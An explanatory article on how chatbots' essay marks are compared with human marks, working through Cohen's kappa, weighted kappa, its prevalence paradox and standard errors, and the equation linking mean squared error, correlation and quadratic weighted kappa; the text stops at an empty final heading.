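# Chatbots as essay markers: what Cohen's kappa, mean squared error and correlation show about agreement with human marks

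## What is compared when a chatbot marks an essay

Automated essay scoring means using a computer program to mark writing, usually with the aim of matching the mark a person would give. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly because marking takes up so much of teachers' time. Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, anyone has been able to get a mark by pasting an essay into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. To test these marks, researchers have a chatbot mark essays that people have already marked, then measure how well the two sets of marks agree. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 such studies from January 2022 to August 2025, all but three of them from 2024 or later.

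### One comparison from start to finish

For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 pieces of work by psychology students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. Most were exam answers, coursework essays and research reports. Academic staff had already marked all of them as part of the students' degrees. The chatbots' marks are compared with the single human mark each piece received after the university's usual moderation.

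The team removed the students' identities and sent each assignment in a separate message to three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each assignment came with a prompt, the written instructions to the model. The fixed part of the prompt was two sentences long, and it told the model to act as an experienced examiner at the university and give a mark on the 0–100 scale.

The team could add other blocks of text to this. One was a rubric, the written marking criteria. Some prompts included the university's full rubric, some included a condensed version with one line per grade band (at Cambridge, 60–69 meant "good knowledge, organised, clearly argued"), and some had no rubric. Another block gave the share of earlier work that had received a mark in each band. A third gave instructions on how to mark, such as assessing each criterion separately before deciding on a mark. No prompt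 included an example essay with its mark, which makes this zero-shot marking.

The three blocks, each with three levels, make 27 possible prompts. The team tried all of them on 153 of the assignments, kept the prompt that gave the smallest errors for each model, and ran it on the other 608. The result for each model was in effect a table with 608 rows and two columns, one for the human mark and one for the chatbot's. Every agreement statistic is calculated from those two columns alone, without the essays or the reasons for the marks.

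Li and colleagues found higher agreement in studies that supplied a detailed rubric along with example essays, but those studies also differed in many other ways. Corsi and colleagues changed only the rubric, which gives better evidence of its effect, though for only one subject. The full version of the rubric helped none of the three models. It made almost no difference to two of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks.

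Other studies use simpler prompts and a different human mark. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark (2026)* covers GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. The prompt contained the question, the mark scheme, the pupil's answer (as an image if handwritten) and a one-line instruction, and the model had to return a single whole number. Two examiners had marked each answer, so the study measures the model's agreement with each examiner and averages the two results.

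### Overall marks, marks per criterion, and scales

A holistic mark sums up the whole essay in one number, while an analytic scheme gives a separate mark for each criterion, such as argument, organisation or grammar. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 37 used analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) explains that analytic marks are appealing because a single overall mark gives a student very little to work with. But analytic marks are harder for people to produce and prone to bias, so the human marks used for comparison may also be less reliable.

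When the marks are per criterion, each row of the table is one criterion on one script. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education (2026)* compares marks on 291 such rows. A prompt that mentions criteria does not always produce a mark for each one. When Corsi and colleagues asked a model to consider each criterion in turn, they also told it to leave that reasoning out of its output and return one mark, so they still compared overall marks.

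Marking scales also differ. School writing tests often use a scale of about 1 to 6, while British universities mark out of 100, though some allow only certain marks. Cambridge and Nottingham permit 17 marks and Manchester Metropolitan 32, and all three allow only 62, 65 and 68 between 60 and 69. Even 17 possible marks leave far more room for a near miss than six do, so rates of exact agreement on the two scales cannot be compared directly.

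### Counting the matches

The simplest way to look at the two columns is to cross-tabulate them. Take an invented case, in which a marker and a chatbot have each marked the same 100 essays from 1 to 4:

| | Chatbot: 1 | Chatbot: 2 | Chatbot: 3 | Chatbot: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker: 1** | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Marker: 2** | 1 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| **Marker: 3** | 0 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 40 |
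| **Marker: 4** | 0 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | 3 | 44 | 47 | 6 | 100 |

Each cell shows how many essays received a particular pair of marks. For instance, the marker gave a 3 and the chatbot gave a 2 to the 14 essays in the third row.

Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical marks. These essays lie on the grid's diagonal from top left to bottom right, and there are 2 + 20 + 24 + 4 = 50 of them, or 50%. Adjacent agreement also counts the 46 essays whose marks differ by one point, which brings it to 96%. High adjacent agreement is not hard to achieve on a four-point scale. A program that gave every essay a 3 would reach 90% adjacent agreement and 40% exact agreement on this grid.

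Bias is the average of chatbot mark minus human mark. The marker's average is 2.70 and the chatbot's is 2.56, so the bias is −0.14, meaning that the chatbot is more severe on average. Large errors can cancel out and leave a bias near zero. The chatbot gave an average of 1.9 to the ten essays that the marker gave a 1, and only 3.05 to the twenty that the marker gave a 4. It spreads its marks less widely than the marker does, so weak essays gain and strong ones lose. This is called compression, and Corsi and colleagues found it in all three of their models, at all three universities.

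On a percentage scale, "adjacent" needs a definition. Corsi and colleagues set it at within three marks, which is one step on the permitted scale in the 60s. They also report band agreement, the share of assignments for which both marks fall in the same degree class. The two measures can differ, since marks of 62 and 68 are not adjacent but both earn an upper second. Among the 106 Cambridge assignments in the final comparison, GPT-5.4's mark was identical to the human mark for 32.1%, within three marks for 49.1%, and in the same class for 58.5%. Its bias was −2.6 marks.

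Details of the marking scale can easily distort exact agreement. When the team averaged the three models' marks, exact agreement at Cambridge fell to 10.4%, although the averaged marks were hardly any less accurate and adjacent agreement, at 50.0%, was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. Exact agreement fell because the average of three permitted marks is usually not itself a mark the university permits. The gap was also wide on the handwritten exams, where a model called Qwen2.5-VL matched the examiner's mark exactly on 28.5% of criteria but came within one mark on 88.7%, probably in part because the study treats the scale in steps of 0.05 of a mark.

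Most studies report a more elaborate measure than the rate of exact agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects that rate for matches expected by chance. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the chatbot's and the human's marks, and a correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together.

### Scoring engines and the essays they left behind

Researchers were checking computers' marks against people's long before chatbots existed. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the first trial, in which clerks typed 272 high-school essays onto punched cards and a program measured 30 features of each, including the number of commas and the average word length. A regression, which finds the weighting of the features that best predicts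 an outcome, then used the measurements to estimate the mark from at least four teachers. The estimates correlated with the teachers' marks at 0.71. Page thought that commas tend to turn up in essays teachers like, not that they make an essay good, and he coined the word "prox" for such a stand-in. For another 138 essays, he printed the correlations among five judges, four of them human, under the title "Which one is the computer?", and readers cannot tell from the figures which one it is. Later engines kept the basic design. The best known is e-rater, which the American testing body ETS has used since 1999, according to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006). Developers of such engines typically started from a few hundred essays on one question, marked in advance by as many people as possible.

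A scoring engine agrees with markers because its builders fitted it to do so on that kind of essay. A chatbot in zero-shot marking has no marked essays to learn from and relies on its general training and the prompt. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) describes a competition that gives some idea of how much marked examples help. It used short answers from an American national reading test. With marked answers to learn from, the best entry scored 0.89 on a weighted form of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In a separate contest without marked answers, on just two questions, the winner scored 0.53.

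Work on the engines also produced collections of marked essays, and many chatbot studies reuse these instead of gathering their own. An earlier review that Li and colleagues cite covered 29 studies, of which 14 used a collection called ASAP and five used one called TOEFL11.

The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition, to see whether scoring engines could mark American state tests. Shermis counts 22,029 essays in the full set, written by pupils in grades 7, 8 and 10 in answer to eight questions. Four of the questions are about a text the pupils had just read. The average length ranges from 94 words on one question to 622 on another, so some essays are a single paragraph. For most questions, each essay has one overall mark, and for the rest, marks for separate traits are combined. To protect the pupils, the organisers ran a program that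 replaced names and most other capitalised words with tags, so a chatbot today marks a slightly different text from the one the human markers read. A check at the time found that this made almost no difference to scoring engines.

The TOEFL11 essays come from the TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study at English-speaking universities. *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) describes 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007 on eight topics, with 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS built the collection mainly for research on detecting a writer's native language, and marking was a secondary use. Two markers gave each essay a mark from 1 to 5, and a third stepped in if the two marks were more than a point apart. The public version reduces the result to low, medium or high. Since 6,568 essays are "medium", a chatbot that always answered "medium" would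 reach 54% exact agreement.

### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these comparisons. Some hold that chatbots agree with human markers about as closely as the markers agree with one another. If so, modest agreement reflects human marking as much as the chatbot's, and nobody should expect much closer agreement.

Others think the agreement is too low and too erratic for marks that count. Corsi and colleagues, who take this view, found that the best model and the best prompt changed from one university to the next.

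Some people consider agreement the wrong test, because a chatbot could arrive at the same marks as a teacher by rewarding long words or smooth sentences. They are concerned with validity, which is whether a mark measures the quality it is meant to measure. Shermis concedes that agreement rates cover only one aspect of validity.

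## Cohen's kappa as agreement corrected for chance

In the invented grid of 100 essays, the marker and the chatbot agreed on the mark for 50. Some of those matches would have occurred even if the chatbot had never read the essays, because both gave many 2s and 3s. Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for such matches.

### Working out kappa from the grid

The marker gave a 3 to 40 essays and the chatbot gave a 3 to 47. Suppose the chatbot had scattered its 47 threes over the pile at random. About 47% of the marker's 40 threes would then have received a 3 from the chatbot as well, which is 18.8 essays. The same sum gives 0.3 matches on a mark of 1, 13.2 on a mark of 2 and 1.2 on a mark of 4, or 33.5 in all. Kappa compares this expected share of matches, p_e = 0.335, with the observed share, p_o = 0.50:

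kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.50 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.25

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that is possible. So the chatbot got a quarter of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A chatbot that matched the marker less often than chance would have a negative kappa. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, shows algebraically that kappa is always lower than exact agreement unless agreement is perfect. So a kappa of 0.5 is a better result than 50% exact agreement.

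Chance agreement is how often the chatbot and the human marker would agree if each awarded the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s as before, but to randomly chosen essays. If both give mostly 3s, they would often agree by chance, so the chatbot has to exceed a high rate of agreement to score above zero on kappa. Most of the arguments about kappa are about this effect.

### Credit for near misses

If the human mark is 4, plain kappa treats a chatbot's mark of 3 as just as bad a disagreement as a mark of 1. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, addressed this by letting some disagreements count more than others. Linear weights count a disagreement by the gap between the two marks, and quadratic weights count it by the square of that gap.

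To work out either version, sort the essays by gap and do the same for the essays that chance would put in each cell. For example, the marker gave twenty 4s and the chatbot gave forty-four 2s, so chance would put 20 × 44 / 100 = 8.8 essays in the cell where those marks meet. The whole grid comes to this:

| Gap between the marks | Essays observed | Essays expected by chance | Linear cost of each | Quadratic cost of each |
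|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 48.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 9 |

Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed cost divided by the expected cost. With linear weights, the observed cost is 46 + 8 = 54 and the expected cost is 48.8 + 33 + 3.6 = 85.4, so kappa is 0.37. With quadratic weights, the costs are 46 + 16 = 62 and 48.8 + 66 + 10.8 = 125.6, so kappa is 0.51. (Charging 1 for every disagreement, whatever its size, gives 50 / 66.5 and brings back the plain kappa of 0.25.)

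The same 100 pairs of marks give kappas of 0.25, 0.37 and 0.51, depending on the weights. The quadratic kappa is highest because nearly 18 essays would be expected to have marks two or more apart by chance, but only four did. Readers therefore need to know which weights a study used to interpret its kappa.

Essay-scoring researchers mostly use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures observed disagreement as the sum of squared errors, or the mean squared error before dividing by the number of essays. In *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) simulated 5,000 marks on a ten-point scale and introduced fewer but larger errors at each step, keeping their total size constant. QWK fell as the errors grew, while linear kappa rose slightly. This is a decent reason to prefer QWK if a few large errors are worse than many small ones.

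### Two classes with 80% agreement

Now suppose marks are only pass or fail, and a chatbot agrees with the marker on 80 essays out of 100 in each of two classes:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only the marker passes it | Only the chatbot passes it | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced class | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mostly passing class | 78 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.05 |

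In the balanced class, the marker and the chatbot each pass half the essays, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. In the other class, each passes 88 of 100 essays, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. Perfect agreement would be about 21 percentage points above chance, and their actual agreement was one point above it. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect because it depends on how common each result is.

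Real data can also produce a low kappa despite high agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave the same verdict on 53 of 60 eyes. Their kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". The paper then rearranges the shared verdicts into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", leaving the disagreements unchanged, which raises kappa to 0.77.

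Longer scales and quadratic weights do not remove the effect. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, invented 1,000 pairs of marks, nearly all of them a pair of 9s. The marks differ on four essays, so exact agreement is 99.6% (the paper prints 99.8%), but QWK is 0.49. Because both raters gave almost every essay a 9, QWK depends on the five essays to which at least one rater gave another mark, and the raters agreed on one of those five.

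### Flaw or feature

According to Xie (2013), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made this behaviour well known in 1990 as a "paradox" of kappa. Many statisticians have since treated it as a defect, including Yannakoudakis and Cummins. They show two tables like the ones above, both with 80% agreement but with kappas of 0.60 and 0.49, and say it is unclear why anyone would want a measure that behaves this way. They also object that, in practice, kappas from different sets of essays cannot be compared, because kappa depends on the spread of the human marks as well as on agreement.

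Critics also object to how kappa models chance agreement. Its correction treats every mark as a possible guess, but a marker who passes 88 essays out of 100 has probably read them and found 88 good enough. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues that if two raters put most cases in one class because most cases belong there, kappa cannot account for their expertise.

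*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes AC1 as a replacement for kappa. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on cases they find hard, and it estimates the share of hard cases from how evenly the ratings are spread across the categories. When nearly every essay passes, this estimate is low, so the correction for chance is small. AC1 is 0.60 for the balanced class and 0.75 for the mostly passing one.

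One argument for kappa comes from the twelve essays that the marker failed. The chatbot also failed twelve, but only two were the same essays, and picking twelve at random would have found 1.4 on average. This chatbot is close to useless for finding failing work, and its kappa of 0.05 reflects that. A chatbot that passed everyone would have a higher exact agreement, 88%, and an AC1 of 0.86, but a kappa of 0. Yannakoudakis and Cummins say in a footnote that a good measure should penalise a system that always gives the most common mark, but AC1, the coefficient they prefer, gives such a system a high score here.

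Another of the paper's examples also seems to support kappa. Two systems mark the same 100 essays, of which the human marker passed 80 and failed 20. The first system passes 20 of the good essays and none of the bad ones, for 40% agreement and a kappa of 0.12. The second passes 60 of the good essays and 15 of the bad ones, for 65% agreement and a kappa of 0. The paper calls this a paradox because the second system has the lower kappa, even though it agrees with the marker more often and its pass rate is closer to the marker's. But the second system passes three-quarters of the good essays and three-quarters of the bad ones, so its decisions don't help to tell them apart. The first system is far too harsh, but every essay it passes is good.

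Kappa measures whether the chatbot can tell the essays in a particular set apart. Exact agreement is the better figure for a student who wants to know how likely the chatbot is to give the same result as the marker. The objection to comparing kappas across sets of essays still holds, and it is serious for anyone who wants to rank chatbots from published studies.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins also simulated 5,000 human marks on a five-point scale and shifted a quarter of them by two points, which fixed exact agreement at 75%. Then they varied how tightly the human marks bunched in the middle. Kappa changed with the bunching, and so did every alternative they tried except the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. It stayed the same because it sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of marks on the scale, regardless of how the marks are spread.

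They repeated the test with a scoring engine and real scripts from the First Certificate in English, an exam marked from 1 to 40, moving the pass mark up the scale. When almost everyone passed or almost everyone failed, kappa dropped far below exact agreement, while the Gwet and Brennan–Prediger coefficients stayed near it. They treated this closeness as the sign of a good measure, but whether it is one is more or less what is in dispute. They advise against using kappa at all and recommend Gwet's coefficient with quadratic weights, alongside a rank correlation.

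### What adjacent agreement hides

Chance correction has faults, but without it a program can get a high agreement score without reading the essays. Suppose the human marks from 1 to 6 on a six-point scale make up 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the essays. A program that gives every essay a 3 is within one point of the human mark on all the 2s, 3s and 4s, so its adjacent agreement is 75%.

If a program gives every essay a 3 and the human marker gives a 3 to 30% of the essays, their exact agreement is 30%. Chance agreement is also 30%, because shuffling the program's identical marks among the essays changes nothing. Kappa is therefore 0, and so is weighted kappa with any weights.

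Compressing marks towards the middle of the scale is a milder form of giving every essay the same mark. A chatbot that does this produces many near misses, and adjacent agreement counts every one as a success. The more the human marks bunch together, the higher adjacent agreement rises without any skill in marking. A study that reports 75% adjacent agreement on a six-point scale should also report the adjacent agreement that a constant mark would have achieved.

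### Categories, weights and essays

Several choices researchers make before calculating kappa can change the result, including the number of categories. In the four-point grid, merging marks of 1 and 2 into "low" and marks of 3 and 4 into "high" raises the number of essays on which the marker and chatbot agree from 50 to 73, and plain kappa from 0.25 to 0.45. QWK falls from 0.51 to the same 0.45, because all versions of kappa are equal when there are only two categories. Yannakoudakis and Cummins also saw QWK fall when they reduced the exam's 40-point scale in steps to three points, and QWK was the most sensitive of the measures they tested.

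Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, which tested chatbots on 1,783 ASAP essays. They reduced the six-point scale to weak, fair and strong before measuring agreement with QWK. They argue, sensibly, that six levels may be finer than a pupil can use and that language models are less reliable when the levels are hard to tell apart. But a 3 and a 4 then count as the same mark while a 2 and a 3 do not, so the resulting QWKs are not comparable with those from studies that kept all six points.

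How the two markers' marks become one human mark makes a difference as well. Doewes and colleagues trained three kinds of scoring engine on six of the eight ASAP questions, using the higher of the two markers' marks, their mean or their sum as the mark to predict. These are the results for the first question with the engine that did best on it:

| Human mark | Plain kappa | Linear kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
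| Higher of the two | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the two | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Sum of the two | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The markers' original marks are the same in every row. Summing them makes a longer scale, on which an exact match is harder, so plain kappa drops. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rises, and the sum gave the highest QWK on all six questions with all three engines. On the third question, QWK rose from 0.68 to 0.70, which reaches a commonly used threshold for accepting a scoring engine. Linear kappa changed least overall, so Doewes and colleagues suggest using it, but they warn that it would need its own threshold.

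Rounding is a more likely cause of the rise in QWK than the longer scale they credit. A longer scale alone cannot fully explain the rise, because doubling every mark would multiply both the observed and expected squared differences between marks by four and leave QWK unchanged. Summing two whole marks avoids the rounding often needed to fit their average to the original scale.

The choice of essays matters at least as much. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, looked at what happens when a testing body takes work it has already marked and marks a sample again, whether with people or with a scoring engine. In their example, the second marking always passes 90% of the answers that passed the first time and fails 60% of those that failed. Only the mix of answers in the sample changes:

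| Share of the sample that passed the first time | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

Exact agreement rises as kappa falls, though the quality of the second marking is the same in every row. McClellan and colleagues found that QWK also shifts with the sample, and they recommend neither kappa nor QWK for this job. Anyone testing a chatbot must also choose whether to take essays as they come or pick equal numbers at each mark. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens put nonrandom sampling high on their list of mistakes because it can substantially bias the estimate of agreement.

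QWK is particularly sensitive to essays far from the average. Doewes and colleagues give an example with three essays, which one rater marks 1, 2 and 3 and the other marks 2, 1 and 3. QWK is 0.50. If both raters instead give the third essay a 4, QWK rises to 0.78, although their marks for the other two have not changed.

Doewes and colleagues took one engine's real results on an ASAP question marked from 0 to 3, with exact agreement of 66% and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77, and moved the matches along the diagonal of the grid of human marks against engine marks. With more of the matches on a mark of 1, QWK fell to 0.60. When they then swapped the 1,000 matches on one mark with the 5 on another, it rose to 0.86. Exact agreement stayed at 66% and the disagreements never changed. QWK was higher when the matches were concentrated at the ends of the scale than when they were in the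 middle. They conclude that nobody should accept or reject an engine on its QWK without looking at the grid, which is good advice for judging chatbots too.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers often translate a kappa into a word, and the words nearly always come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
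|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 or higher |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch presented a general method for analysing disagreements between observers and illustrated it with two neurologists who had sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could discuss such figures consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. They had no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any purpose.

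The labels have since become a convention, but they make kappa look more stable than it is. Agreement in the invented grid is "fair" with no weights or linear weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights. The pass/fail chatbot's agreement is "moderate" in one class and "slight" in the other, even though it matches 80% of the human marks in both. Whether a given kappa is good enough depends on what the marks are for, which the bands don't reflect.

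### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from 100 essays is an estimate, and another 100 essays from the same students would give a different one. The usual quick formula for its standard error, where n is the number of essays, is:

standard error ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

For the invented grid, the standard error is 0.05 / 0.665 = 0.075. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of kappa, from 0.10 to 0.40. So a different chatbot with a kappa of 0.35 on another hundred essays might be no better. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many essays.

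The quick formula for kappa's standard error, which Cohen published in 1960, is wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) showed in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that it rests on contradictory assumptions and tends to give too large a value. In their example of 200 cases with a kappa of 0.43, it gives 0.062 instead of the correct 0.054.

The quick formula is close enough for a rough check. In the balanced pass/fail class, both formulas give a standard error of 0.08, but in the mostly passing class the quick formula gives 0.19 and the corrected one 0.11. Even with the corrected figure, the kappa of 0.05 has a wide interval, from about −0.17 to 0.27, because the estimate depends heavily on a handful of failing essays. Weighted kappa needs a different formula, which Fleiss and colleagues also supply.

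### The size and direction of errors

Unweighted kappa treats marks as unordered categories, so it ignores the size of each error. Suppose a human marker gives each mark from 1 to 4 to 25 essays, and two chatbots each match 60 of the 100 marks. The first chatbot marks ten 1s as 2s and ten 2s as 1s, and does the same with 3s and 4s, so its 40 errors are all one point. The second confuses 1s with 3s and 2s with 4s in the same numbers, so its 40 errors are all two points. Both have an unweighted kappa of 0.47. With quadratic weights, which penalise larger errors more, the first chatbot's kappa is 0.84 and the second's is 0.36.

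Even with weights, however, a chatbot that is too severe can have exactly the same kappa as one that is too generous by the same amount. Swapping the rows and columns of the original grid, so that the chatbot and the marker exchange marks, changes the bias from −0.14 to +0.14 but leaves plain kappa at 0.25 and QWK at 0.51.

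## How mean squared error, correlation and weighted kappa fit together

Kappa has no units, and a teacher may want a plainer measure, such as how many marks a chatbot is usually out by or whether it puts essays in the right order. Mean squared error (MSE) measures the size of the errors, and correlation measures how well the order matches. The chatbot with the best weighted kappa may not have the lowest MSE or the highest correlation. A single equation connects all three statistics and shows why.

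### Errors and correlations

In the invented grid of 100 essays, the chatbot made no error on 50, a one-point error on 46 and a two-point error on four. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, here (46 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 100 = 0.54 points. MSE squares each error before averaging, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Here it is (46 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.62. Because MSE is in squared points, many studies take its square root, the RMSE, which is 0.79 points here. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and a wide gap between them means there are a few large errors among many small ones.

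Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of marks divided by the product of their standard deviations (SDs). The SD is the usual measure of how widely marks spread, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. In the grid, it is 0.90 for the marker and 0.65 for the chatbot. To calculate the covariance, each essay's distance from the marker's mean is multiplied by its distance from the chatbot's mean, and the products are averaged over all the essays. The covariance here is 0.318, so r = 0.318 / (0.90 × 0.65) = 0.54. The MAE is also 0.54, but this is a coincidence. An r of 1 means that the pairs of marks lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height.

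Spearman's rho is the same calculation with each mark replaced by its rank, and it comes to 0.53 in the grid. It equals 1 whenever the two orders match, even if the chatbot gives the good essays similar marks and spreads out the weak ones. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) uses rho for rubric marks because it does not assume a straight-line relationship. On short scales, most essays tie with many others. Yannakoudakis and Cummins warn that both correlations become less reliable as ties increase. They suggest that Kendall's tau-b may work better because it counts pairs of essays that the two sets of marks put in the same order or in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties.

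### The equation that connects them

The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, where variance is the square of the SD. Writing this out in terms of the marks gives

MSE = s_h² + s_m² − 2·r·s_h·s_m + (difference of means)²

where s_h is the SD of the human marks and s_m the SD of the chatbot's. For the grid, this is 0.81 + 0.43 − 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.62, as before.

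Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares this MSE with the one that would result from shuffling the chatbot's marks among the essays. Shuffling leaves the means and SDs the same, but r falls to zero on average, so the term containing r drops out of the equation. Therefore

QWK = 1 − MSE / (s_h² + s_m² + (difference of means)²)

For the grid, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.62 / 1.256 = 0.51, the same as by the usual method, which needs a table of gaps and weights. All three statistics can be calculated from the two means, the two SDs and r, but the MAE and rho cannot, because they depend on the individual marks.

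Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, rewrote QWK in terms of squared errors because the usual definition, which uses tables of counts, obscures its link to MSE and correlation. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, credit an earlier formula of this kind to Schuster (2004).

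QWK has the same formula as the concordance correlation coefficient, which is used in medical and laboratory research. Lin (1989) proposed the coefficient in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* as an index of how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line, where the two readings are equal. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, explain it as r multiplied by a penalty for differences in mean and spread. The penalty is at most 1, so QWK can equal a positive r but never exceed it. In the grid, r is 0.54 and the penalty is 0.94, so QWK is 0.54 × 0.94 = 0.51.

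The equations are exact if the marks are equally spaced and the variances are averages over all n essays. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which makes almost no difference with a hundred essays. Software can cause bigger discrepancies. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that tests scoring engines, notes that versions before 7.0 rounded fractional marks before calculating QWK and later ones do not. It also warns that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, leaves out any mark that neither marker gave, unless the user supplies the full list of possible marks. If neither marker gives a 3, for example, a 2 and a 4 are treated as only one mark apart.

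QWK, MSE and r all assume that marks are equally spaced, so all three have the same problem if the step from 1 to 2 means more than the step from 4 to 5. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a study of scoring engines, chose QWK partly because it considered essay marks to be distinct grades, which it said ruled out Pearson's r and MSE. That reason does not hold up, because QWK can be calculated from those two statistics and the spread of the marks.

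Readers can also use the equation to calculate statistics that a study left out. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports QWK, the bias and both SDs, which are enough to calculate r and MSE if all four figures describe the same set of essays. Most of the study's figures are averages over several sets, so the calculation does not work for them.

### Four imaginary chatbots

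Suppose the human marks for a large set of essays have a mean of 60 and an SD of 10. Chatbot A gives every essay ten marks too few. Chatbot B ranks the essays in the same order as the human markers but compresses the marks, so that an essay ten marks above the mean gets three above it. Chatbot C's marks have the same mean and SD as the human marks but are scattered around them. Chatbot D gives every essay 60.

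| Chatbot | Mean | SD | r | MSE | RMSE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always ten marks severe | 50 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.67 |
| B: perfect order, compressed | 60 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 7 | 0.55 |
| C: right mean and spread, scattered | 60 | 10 | 0.755 | 49 | 7 | 0.755 |
| D: 60 for everyone | 60 | 0 | undefined | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Chatbots A and B tie for the highest correlation. D's correlation is undefined because its marks do not vary, so the formula would divide by zero. B and C tie for the lowest MSE, and A has the same MSE as D, although D has not read the essays. C has the highest QWK, followed by A, B and D.

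Rearranging the equation for MSE shows what kind of error each chatbot makes:

MSE = (difference of means)² + (s_h − s_m)² + 2·s_h·s_m·(1 − r)

A's MSE of 100 comes entirely from the difference in means. B's 49 and D's 100 come entirely from the difference in spread, and C's 49 comes entirely from the imperfect correlation. In the grid of 100 essays, these three parts are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.54, so imperfect correlation accounts for most of that chatbot's MSE.

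B and C have the same MSE but very different QWKs. Pandit and Schuller worked out how far apart two such QWKs can be. With an MSE of 49 and a human SD of 10, QWK can range from 0.55, which is chatbot B's value, to 0.87. A chatbot would reach 0.87 by exaggerating, giving 77 to an essay worth 70 and 43 to one worth 50. Its errors would be the same size as B's but in the opposite direction. QWK penalises exaggeration less because a wider spread of chatbot marks also raises the error expected by chance.

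### Which chatbot a teacher should choose

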